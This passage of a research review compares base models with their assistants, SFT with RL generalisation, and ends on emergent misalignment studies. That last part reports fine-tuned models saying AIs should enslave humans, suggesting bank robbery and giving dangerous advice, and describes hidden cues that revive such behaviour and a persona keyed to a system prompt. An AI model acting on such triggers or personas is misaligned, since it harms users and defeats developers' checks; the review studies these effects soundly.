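|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 15.2 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| Logic | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 4.5 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Maths, written answers | 3.9 | 18.6 | 1.1 | 54.8 |
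| Total, all types | 6.7 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

The ordinary assistant's total accuracy rose by only about 1.5 points, but its result changed on about 15% of the questions, and comparing averages would have missed nearly all of these changes. Some of them come from random sampling rather than training. INTELLECT-2, which further RL seems to have left almost unchanged, still shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains, which gives a rough idea of the noise in a strong model.

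### Did the models forget culture and knowledge?

The category names are misleading. "Culture" consists of two tasks: judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and choosing a film to recommend. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about a passage, as well as recalling general facts. Harmon and colleagues grouped the tests partly by similar patterns of forgetting, which makes forgetting look more concentrated than it would if the categories had been chosen beforehand.

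In liberal arts, which includes history, law, geography and philosophy, the assistant forgot 5.3% and gained 4.6%. That loss should have been larger if post-training had erased much of the model's knowledge of the world.

The difference in prompts may explain part of the loss on the two culture tasks. Both tasks have conventions that are hard to guess, such as what makes a film the right recommendation. The base model's prompt includes worked examples that show the convention, while the assistant has to infer it from the question. Giving the assistant the same examples would test this explanation.

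Larger models generally forgot less. From 3 to 32 billion parameters, total forgetting fell from 8.5% to 6.7% in Qwen2.5's ordinary assistants and from 13.0% to 8.4% in its coding assistants. The ordinary assistants' gains also shrank, from 10.5% to 8.2%. Forgetting of knowledge was an exception to the trend, at 6.8% with 3 billion parameters and 23.4% with 14 billion. The smallest coding assistant gained only 7.4% in total, so it was about 5.6 points less accurate than its base model on these tests.

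The breadth of the tuning data seems to matter more than size. OpenMath2, tuned only on maths, forgot 28.8% and gained 4.2%. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 started from the same scores, but forgot 9.3% and gained 15.4%.

Some of the measured forgetting is a failure to answer in the required form. When options contained numbers, models tuned for reasoning about code sometimes replied with the number instead of the option's letter, or put the answer inside a program. Harmon and colleagues used a language model instead of a fixed text search to identify the answers, which reduced the most extreme results but left the overall pattern in place. They also tested coding models that had not yet been instruction-tuned, and forgetting appeared much larger with the prompt meant for assistants than with worked examples. They acknowledge that their measure can reflect a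 failure to elicit knowledge and that many gains may come from better elicitation.

Averaging a model's weights from before and after training prevented losses in image classifiers, but did not do so reliably in language models. It slightly improved one reasoning model whose weights had changed little during training (the change, measured as a vector, was 1.8% as long as the original weights). When the change was about 20%, the averaged model often repeated words without ever giving an answer.

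### Judgements that assistants cannot make

If post-training suppresses an ability, the base model should do better on tasks where its assistant fails. Spangher, Ho and colleagues ran such a check in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026). In their main experiment, they asked 14 assistants from five families to judge qualities of texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For 884 of 1,270 qualities, scores were still rising with the models' general capability. For 321, scores had reached the models' level on simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. For the other 65, scores had levelled off below that.

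Many of those 65 depend on social knowledge, such as a community's in-jokes. People can often judge them. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and agreement was moderate or high for 76% of those 37.

One experiment tested whether post-training caused the plateau by comparing seven base models with their assistants, at sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Both models in a pair got the same plain-text prompt, which included six worked examples of mechanical rules. The rules were unrelated to the qualities being judged, so the examples showed how to answer without revealing any answers. Each model then judged 300 texts, and its score was its agreement with the consensus of the other assistants, adjusted for how consistently it answered. The table shows each assistant's score minus its base model's, on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

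| | Still rising | Reached the level | Levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven pairs | +0.034 | +0.036 | +0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.123 | +0.108 | +0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.011 | −0.013 | −0.040 |

On average, the base models did not recover what their assistants missed. The 95% confidence interval for the last average runs from −0.005 to +0.021, so post-training made little difference on those 65 qualities.

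This is evidence against a large, general loss of judgement, but the results for individual pairs weaken it. Spangher and colleagues ran three checks in advance to see whether each base model could do the task at all. Only the Qwen2.5-32B pair passed all three on the full set, and its base model beat the assistant on every kind of quality. The base version of Gemma-3-12B gave usable answers for 49% of the qualities. In the weaker pairs, the assistant's lead may therefore partly reflect a base model that couldn't follow the prompt.

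Agreement with a consensus of assistants is also a biased standard for comparing assistants with base models. If post-training gave all the assistants the same wrong habit, a base model without it would score lower for answering correctly. A similar mismatch appeared when the researchers tested GPT-5.6, which was more accurate than the best of the 14 models on the mechanical rules (0.93 against 0.86) but agreed with the consensus less than the top three did (0.58 against 0.67). The authorship study scored answers against the truth and found that post-training made them worse. Human labels would allow a fairer test of social judgement.

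### Does one unfamiliar test predict another?

Each of these studies uses its own tests, and a result on one test may be a poor guide to results on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that does well on one OOD test also does well on others. They tuned OPT and OLMo 2, two families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using at most 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset. They then tested the models on seven other datasets of the same general kind.

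A model that has learned the task better will tend to score higher on every test, so raw scores would be correlated for an uninteresting reason. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues took measurements at many points in a tuning run. For each OOD test d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the OOD score from the score s_t on familiar data at time t. The residual

e_t,d = (OOD score on test d at time t) − f_d(s_t)

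shows how much better or worse the model did than expected. Suppose a model with 90% on familiar data should get 75% on one test and 60% on another, but gets 79% and 55%. Its residuals are +4 and −5. If the residuals on two tests usually rise and fall together over the run, the tests agree about which versions generalise well.

The researchers found no consistent pattern in the correlations between tests. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and larger models did not show stronger agreement. Final scores also varied widely. After tuning on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with similar wording, where guessing gives 50%. It beat OLMo 2 32B by 16 points on a science dataset but lost to it by 20 points on PAWS.

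Noise may partly explain the lack of agreement. OLMo 2's scores changed fairly smoothly during tuning, so there may have been little real variation left after the researchers removed the effect of in-distribution performance. They also tuned the models on one narrow task and did not compare them with untuned base models. Still, tests of a single skill can rank two models in opposite orders, so a result on clinical calculations is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks in general.

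### Base models that have already seen instructions

All these comparisons assume that the base model has had no assistant training, which is only partly true of many recent models. Qwen2's pretraining data includes some text written by earlier Qwen models, as well as instruction data for many tasks. Olmo 3's pretraining data includes some text chosen to improve question answering. Web pages written since late 2022 also contain many conversations with ChatGPT.

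Base models can also refuse requests. In a 2024 test with 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their assistant versions. LLaMA 1 refused about half even though its pretraining data predate ChatGPT, so exposure to chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is a common sentence on the web, and a base model may predict it as an assistant's reply. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and often included a claim not to understand, while those of its assistant version came with long moral explanations.

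The three models also differed in how they handled the chat template. Qwen's base model had no trouble with it, while Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. This suggests that Qwen's base model had seen text in that format, or a similar one, before post-training.

When a base model's pretraining includes instruction data, comparing it with its assistant can understate the benefit or harm of assistant-style training. Suppose a base model would score 40% on an unfamiliar task without such data and 55% with it, and its assistant scores 60%. The measured Δ is +5 points, although assistant-style training as a whole added 20. If the same data had lowered the base model's score, the comparison would understate the harm. Most of the pairs that Harmon and colleagues tested descend from Qwen2.5 base models, and three of Munjal and colleagues' eight pairs are Qwen3. If the developers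 continued to include instruction data in pretraining, as they did with Qwen2, comparisons of these pairs measure only the part of the change that came after pretraining.

### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest improvement would be to run both sampling methods on both models. If Kimi-K2's assistant still trailed the base model on MedCalc after 20 answers with different beginnings, the case that fine-tuning damaged it would be much stronger. Using the same temperature for both models is not quite enough, because one may put most of its probability on a few tokens and give less varied answers. Researchers could choose the best temperature for each model on a separate set of questions, then report both pass@1 and pass@20.

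Prompts need similar care because a chat template handicaps most base models, and plain text may handicap an assistant. Researchers should test each model in both formats, with and without worked examples, and choose its best prompt on separate questions. For judgements of truth or social meaning, examples can give away part of the answer, so the unrelated mechanical rules that Spangher and colleagues used are a good choice.

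The same grader should read both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and a person should check a sample of the failures. Running each model twice would show how many answers change by chance. Losses and gains from the base model to the assistant are meaningful only where they exceed that number.

The hardest condition to meet is a clean base model, one not trained on question-answering data, because few developers publish their pretraining data. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developers do. Researchers could test a checkpoint from before the question-answering data was added, another from the end of pretraining, and the finished assistant on several kinds of task that appear in none of the tuning data. If performance dropped between the first two checkpoints, comparing the assistant only with the official base model would miss that harm.

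## Whether supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning generalises further

To separate the effects of SFT and RL, researchers train copies of the same model with each method and test them on the same unfamiliar inputs. The first well-known experiment of this kind strongly favoured RL, but in later experiments researchers attributed much of that result to the SFT data.

### One rule in training, another in the test

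*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used two tasks. In a card game, the model receives four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. The prompt stated the rule in both training and the test. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learned to state its turns in compass words such as "northeast", then had to use words such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

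The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Applying RL directly to it failed on the card game, because its output rambled and the grading program could find no answers to reward. The researchers therefore began with some SFT. From that checkpoint, they either continued with SFT on expert answers or switched to RL, using equal compute. The table gives results under the changed rules, measured as the percentage of hands solved in the card game and the percentage of individual steps taken correctly in navigation.

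| Task | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Under the training rule, SFT apparently kept up with RL except on card images, where no SFT run scored much above 30%. The table omits Δ because the starting checkpoint had already undergone some SFT.

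RL's gains are modest, and the most striking figure is the 79-point loss after SFT in text navigation. That loss may overstate how much the model got wrong. A model whose only mistake was to keep using compass words could still get many steps right, because both sets of commands include "forward" and "stop". But it might never reach those steps, because the published example routes begin with a turn and an episode ends after two failed attempts at a step.

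Chu and colleagues also changed what the models saw and kept the rules the same. After training on black cards, success on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training on routes in New York, success on routes around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT. The second test has only 18 routes, so SFT's drop there is a single route, while RL gained 11.

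RL's advantage had limits. In the card game, the model could revise its formula after a program told it what was wrong. Success under the new rule rose by 0.5 points when RL training allowed one attempt and by 6.0 points when it allowed ten. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rule when it started from a navigation checkpoint that SFT had overfitted, which got fewer than 1% of steps right under that rule.

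### Why RL might stay close to the base model

The usual explanation is that RL trains a model on its own answers. Treat each whole answer i to a prompt as a single choice with probability p_i and reward r_i, and let r̄ be the average reward. The update pushes the model's internal score for answer i by an amount proportional to

p_i · (r_i − r̄).

Therefore, a correct answer that the model already gives often gets a much stronger push than an equally correct one it rarely gives. In SFT, the push on the training answer is 1 − p_i, which is largest when the model is least likely to give that answer. Every other answer j gets a push of −p_j, even if it is correct.

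Suppose a base model's usual method works 60% of the time (an invented figure), and a teacher uses another correct method that the base model almost never tries.

| Answer | Base model | After RL | After SFT on the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Correct, teacher's method | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At the start, the average reward is 0.61. RL pushes the usual method up by 0.60 × 0.39 = 0.234 and the teacher's method up by only 0.004. SFT pushes the teacher's method up by 0.99 and the usual method down by 0.60. Both trained models end up correct 95% of the time, but the SFT model has changed far more.

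Researchers measure such a change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the penalty term of the usual RL objective. For a base model π₀ and a trained model π, it is

D_KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) · ln [π₀(y) / π(y)].

It is zero if the two models give every answer y the same probability, and it grows when the trained model makes the base model's common answers rare. In the example it is 0.53 after RL and 2.25 after SFT.

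*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) connects this quantity with forgetting. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), it measures forgetting by the divergence from the base model, averaged over prompts from a task. The main finding of *RL's Razor*, as reported in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), is that SFT caused a larger shift and more forgetting than RL did when models adapted to new tasks. However, divergence measures how much a model's answers have changed, and the change can be for the better. If the teacher's method in the example also worked on harder problems, the model further from the base would generalise better.

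Huan and colleagues (2025) studied how training on maths affects performance in other subjects. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, RL on maths improved performance on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning, while SFT on maths often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The RL models also stayed closer to their base models. But the SFT models learned from answers written by a different model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, so the experiment varied the source of the answers as well as the training method.

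If RL generalises further only because it stays close to the base model, SFT that is kept close should generalise about as well. Lin and colleagues tried keeping SFT close by penalising changes in the weights and KL divergence from the base model. The penalties helped models follow changed instructions, but more varied training prompts helped more, and the penalties sometimes lowered scores on harder problems. Lambert suggests that RL from human feedback also has an advantage because it scores whole responses and trains the model to avoid some of them, whereas SFT adjusts one token at a time towards a fixed text. RL from human feedback may, however, make responses less varied.

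### Prompts that never change

In Chu and colleagues' training data, the sentence stating the rule was the same in every prompt, so a model could ignore it without doing worse in training. Lin and colleagues suspected that SFT models had learned to ignore it. They repeated the card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but in the test prompts these had other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

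After SFT on bare answers, both models scored 0% with renamed commands. When the researchers kept the renamed prompts but had the program accept only the old words, the Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time and the Llama model 90%. Both could therefore still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the new names. When every training example used four random words as commands and explained them, success with unseen names rose to between 84% and 92%. Success with the original commands was 91% for both models.

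This is good evidence that the collapse on renamed commands came from the training data. The navigation task also kept the same list of allowed commands throughout SFT, so its collapse probably has the same cause, although Lin and colleagues did not repeat that task.

The card game needed more than varied prompts. The table shows the Llama model's success in per cent.

| Training | Face cards 10 (trained rule) | Face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
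|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT with written reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| RL after brief SFT with reasoning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Training on varied rules taught the model to read a face card's new value, but it still solved only 6% of hands under the rule that Chu and colleagues tested. That rule also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training hands did not contain. Training on examples with written reasoning raised success to 86%, even though the prompts in those examples never varied. The unvaried prompt therefore explains the failure in Sokoban better than it explains the original card result.

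With both changes, SFT beat RL in every column except five cards. This is a fair result for SFT as a technique, but RL contributed to it, because the written reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained with RL on each task. They kept only its correct answers. They also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, so the scores are probably higher than a developer could expect on a rule they hadn't foreseen. In Sokoban, the RL run with Llama reached only 43% on the training task, so SFT's win there is weak evidence that SFT would beat a successful RL run.

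### Examples that are too hard

Another possible cause is that SFT trains on every example equally, whereas the RL method GRPO learns almost nothing from problems that the model always or never solves. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that GRPO in effect filters out these problems, and that SFT generalises worse because it trains on them.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The model first answered each training example eight times. They called an example easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT separately on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard examples. To test object naming OOD, they used artistic pictures, as well as photographs chosen to mislead classifiers.

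Training a 7-billion-parameter model on medium-difficulty examples raised its accuracy by 7.3 points on familiar photographs and by 1.4 points on each of the two out-of-distribution sets, artistic pictures and misleading photographs. Training on hard examples raised accuracy on familiar photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic pictures and 6.2 points on misleading photographs. Training on easy examples did not lower accuracy, but improved it little on familiar photographs.

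A developer who checked only the results on familiar images could not have told the medium and hard sets apart. The effect was much smaller in a second task, finding an object in a picture from a description, where hard examples changed OOD accuracy by between −3.5 and +0.4 points. Some hard photographs may also have doubtful labels, which would harm training for a different reason. Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard examples generalised better than RL, used less compute and was more stable. Their filter involves sampling answers from the model and marking them, which is also part of the RL procedure.

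### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL also trains on more text than SFT in most comparisons. When both methods use the same problems, SFT typically trains on one answer to each, while RL may sample eight. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on about 17,000 maths problems and evaluating it on 12 sets of questions about other subjects, including science, planning, medicine and common sense.

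The SFT answers came from Qwen3-14B, which is a stronger model, and from the copy of the base model already trained with RL. Some runs used one correct answer per problem. Other runs used about 138,000 answers, as many as RL had used, and roughly 99,000 of these were wrong. The table gives the average score on the 12 sets.

| Training on maths | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
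|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| SFT on answers from the RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| SFT on the best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The base model scored 33.8 and the RL model 43.8. With equal amounts of data, SFT on the RL-trained copy's answers tied with RL. The best mixture, nine parts from the RL-trained copy and one part from Qwen3-14B, was 0.6 points ahead, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4 and the researchers trained each model only once. They found a similar tie with Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

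The extra training time alone did not produce the gain. When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of answers to match the compute, scores on other subjects were lower. The wrong answers seem to have done no damage. Replacing about 10,000 of them with new correct ones changed the average only from 43.7 to 43.4, perhaps because most of the steps in the wrong answers were sound.

Nearly all of RL's lead over the best mixture came from two tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, on which format was probably the main difficulty. The model trained on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far worse than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question, and 0.8% on the related MMLU-Pro+. It probably rarely gave an answer the grader could read. Without these two tests, the averages with one answer per problem are 37.5 for the base model, 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers,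 44.5 for the best mixture and 44.7 for RL.

The same caution applies to RL's transfer from maths to other subjects, because four of the 12 tests account for almost 90% of its ten-point lead over the base model. On the other eight, RL raised the average score by only 1.7 points. The researchers put the questions to the base model in a chat template too, so some of the large gains may come from learning to answer in that format.

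### A theorem about rare methods

Hou and colleagues think a larger set of answers helps because it contains more of the unusual methods for solving a problem. A language model sorted the methods in the training answers into 138 kinds. One answer per problem from the RL-trained copy covered 101 of them, and eight per problem covered 132. When the researchers left the rarer methods out of the SFT data, the trained model used them less on MMLU-Pro, and the number of correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40. So the data influence which methods a model tries, though a count of methods is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

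They also prove a theorem about a much simpler model. Each question has K correct methods, and each method has its own clue in the prompt. In the SFT data one method is common and the others are rare, with p_k standing for the share of method k. An OOD prompt contains only one kind of clue, so only one method works. For large K, the theorem gives three results:

- After RL, the error is at most proportional to 1/K³, whichever methods the test requires.
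- After SFT, the same holds if every required method had a share of at least 1/log K.
- After SFT, the model is right at most half the time if every required method had a share of 1/K or less.

SFT generalises to methods that appear often enough in its training data, and RL generalises to all of them. The proof assumes a single attention layer, clues that do not overlap, an output layer that already links each clue to its answer, and training in one large step. In this setup, RL maximises the exact total probability of all correct answers, so it never has to find a method by sampling it.

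The result depends heavily on that last assumption. The simplified model also starts with no preference among the methods, so RL can strengthen them all equally. A real base model has strong preferences, and RL on sampled answers strengthens a rare method only slightly, as in the example with the teacher. Yue and colleagues found that RL made some problems harder to solve than before, which is not what we would expect if it strengthened every method equally.

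The theorem also explains the benefit of more data less well than it seems to. The methods' shares add up to one, so at most log K of them can reach the threshold of 1/log K. If K is 1,000, that is six methods. Drawing more answers from the same model leaves each method's share about the same, so more data alone would not raise a rare method's share to the threshold.

### Where RL drifts further

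RL may keep a model's answers close to those of the base model while the reasoning before each answer changes a great deal. When a program checks only the final answer, a model can give familiar words new meanings or drop grammar without losing any reward. Sullivan and Koller call this language drift and define it as

LD(π) = E_x[D_KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

the average divergence between how people would reason and answer, given prompt x, and how the model does. SFT on worked examples penalises a model for departing from their wording, reasoning included.

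They prove that SFT limits this drift to an amount that depends on its training data and starting model, whereas RL with verifiable rewards sets no finite limit. The proof treats an RL run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, so it shows how much drift the reward permits. Real training takes small steps and may never drift far. In their experiments, models drifted more under RL than under SFT when the task was new to the base model, so that RL could not succeed just by strengthening existing behaviour. Separate RL runs from the same starting model and data also developed different writing styles.

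This is compatible with the view that RL stays close to the base model, since RL can settle on a nearby solution only if one exists. In the invented example, the base model's usual method already worked 60% of the time. If it had never worked, RL would have had to reinforce a less usual one.

A further theorem states that any cap on language drift also caps the reward a model can reach. This implies less than it may seem to, because drift here includes the answers. A model that solves a hard problem more reliably than people do counts as having drifted, even if its reasoning is in ordinary English. DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides practical evidence of a trade-off. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller cite its developers' report that penalising this made the text more readable but lowered performance.

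### The differences that remain

The performance of SFT models collapses under a changed rule mostly because their training data is narrow. The collapse largely disappears when the prompts vary and the examples include reasoning. RL's lead on other subjects disappears when SFT uses as many answers as RL does and they come from a suitable source.

The source of the answers still matters. With equal numbers of answers, SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B scored seven points below RL. According to Hou and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise found that training on a model's own samples reduces forgetting. In the experiments where SFT did best on text tasks, its data came largely or entirely from models already trained with RL. SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but these experiments don't show that SFT alone could have produced the same result. RL depends more on the starting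 model, because that model must already write answers a program can mark.

No experiment has yet repeated the original comparison with everything but the training method matched. Researchers could save every answer that an RL run samples in the navigation task, then use SFT to train a fresh copy of the same checkpoint on the successful ones, in the same order and with the same varied prompts. If that copy still did worse than the RL model with new commands, the cause would have to be the way RL updates the model, including what the model learns from failed answers.

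## How trained traits and values carry over to new situations

Most of the experiments on SFT and RL scored answers as right or wrong, but post-training is also supposed to give an assistant a character. Developers want a model that learned honesty from medical questions to be honest about tax returns too. Researchers have found that some traits, both good and bad, spread far beyond their training data, while others showed much less clearly outside the chat format.

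### Misalignment from insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users seemed to be novices, and the answers never mentioned the flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the study, Evans gives an example in which the model was asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs and said that AIs should enslave humans. The model also gave dangerous advice without warning the user.

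It did this only some of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports the original rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is fairer because those questions weren't chosen for their results.

Betley and colleagues also tuned models on three comparison datasets. One paired the requests with secure code. In another, users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The third contained examples of compliance with harmful requests. Models tuned on these datasets rarely, if ever, gave malicious answers to the eight questions. The model trained on undisclosed flaws also still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

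Not every model shows the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code tuning in all four of its model families. The two open models in that study also have more than 200 billion parameters.

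Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to cause more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and found this with every such dataset. A model tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a similar result from Imperial College London with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports.

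### Whether assistant training protects a model

One possible explanation is that narrow tuning erodes the assistant's earlier safety training and exposes the model's underlying behavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defends a version of this idea. If this were the whole explanation, the same tuning should have little effect on a base model, which has little safety training to erode.

Betley's group also tuned base models on the insecure code. These models answered every question with code unless the researchers put it in a template like those in the training data. With that template, according to Evans, they gave malicious answers more often than assistants tested the same way. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require assistant training, which may offer some protection against it.

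Schreiber and Goldstein compared the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the score was after tuning on insecure code than on secure code.

| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
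| DeepSeek-V3.1, assistant | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 1.34 | 2.29 |

Here the assistant lost about twice as much as its base model, whose loss in the first run was not statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Evans's result, at least partly because he compares how often the models misbehave after tuning, while the table compares how much they changed. For example, if an assistant's score falls from 9 to 5 and a base model's from 6 to 4, the assistant has changed more but still behaves better. The two studies also used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

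Across all their models, Schreiber and Goldstein found that those with better initial alignment had larger drops in alignment after fine-tuning (r = −0.60). They take this as a sign that fine-tuning erodes existing alignment. But models that start with more alignment also have more to lose, and the researchers accept that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

Safety training made little difference in the SFT experiments of Wang and colleagues. After bad-advice tuning, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But when they used RL to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. They suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because it generates the answers it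 learns from.

A base model's behavior only weakly predicts which questions its misaligned fine-tuned version will misbehave on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored misaligned assistants and their base models on 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful subjects. The average correlation between the two was 0.30 on each set, so the base model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the tuned model's. Some of the base model's disposition may come back, but the tuning data must be adding a good deal, since mere reversion should make the two misbehave on the same questions.

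Stopping training early can prevent much of the misalignment. After 8 of 40 training steps, the DeepSeek assistant had learned at least 93% of the coding task, and Schreiber and Goldstein could not yet detect any misalignment. They conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task. But Evans reports that misaligned answers increase gradually, and that the insecure and secure models visibly differ very early in training. Both could be right, since a small early difference might not be statistically significant in a test with 720 answers per model.

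### When the prompt asks for the bad behaviour

The dataset in which users asked for insecure code contained the same answers as the harmful one. Only the requests differed. The persona selection model offers a neat explanation, because an answer is evidence about the speaker's character only if some characters are more likely to give it than others. For a malicious and a helpful persona, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

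odds after = odds before × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful).

Suppose the odds of a malicious persona start at 1 to 99. A malicious assistant hides a flaw in its code half the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 0.5% of the time. One such answer multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 50%. If the user asked for the flaw, both personas would supply it, say 90% of the time. The odds are then multiplied by 1, and the probability stays at 1%. (All these numbers are invented.)

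Inoculation prompting is a training method in which the developer adds an instruction to behave badly during training and removes it afterwards. Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example. The trained model showed no emergent misalignment when given no system prompt or an ordinary one.

Wichers and colleagues proposed the same method in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In a toy experiment, they trained a model to give playful, brief answers, using training prompts that asked for brevity. When tested without that request, the model was almost as playful as one trained normally but had learned almost none of the brevity. Prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to be better at keeping the model from learning it. One prompt brought out a trait more strongly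 than the training answers did, and training then reduced the trait. This fits the Bayesian account, since a model that expects very brief answers will treat moderately brief ones as evidence for a wordier speaker.

However, Tan and colleagues could still bring the bad behaviour back, easily with the instruction "You are evil" and to some degree with "You write insecure code". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such triggers systematically. They asked the usual eight questions, first as written and then with a feature of the training data added, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

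| Model and training | Plain questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users asked for | near 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | near 0 | 0.41 |

The first row changes what the original comparison means, because a dataset that had seemed harmless causes misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the question resembles the training requests. In GPT-4o, the rate is only 0.3%. The middle rows are more worrying for developers, who would normally test with plain questions and find almost no misalignment. Further training on good examples works better but doesn't remove the misalignment completely. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misalignment to 0.1%,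 but they didn't test it with cues that resembled the training requests.

Some of the cues that trigger a trained persona are hard to explain as inference about character. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. During training the system prompt said "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the copies their name, in the answer format of the 90 examples. The copies almost never replied "Hitler" without a system prompt and nearly always did with the one used in training. Many also replied "Hitler" when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, which a model responding to the meaning of the instruction should not have done. These copies had apparently associated the persona with a few words, much as Tülu 3 associated code with the word "elucidate".

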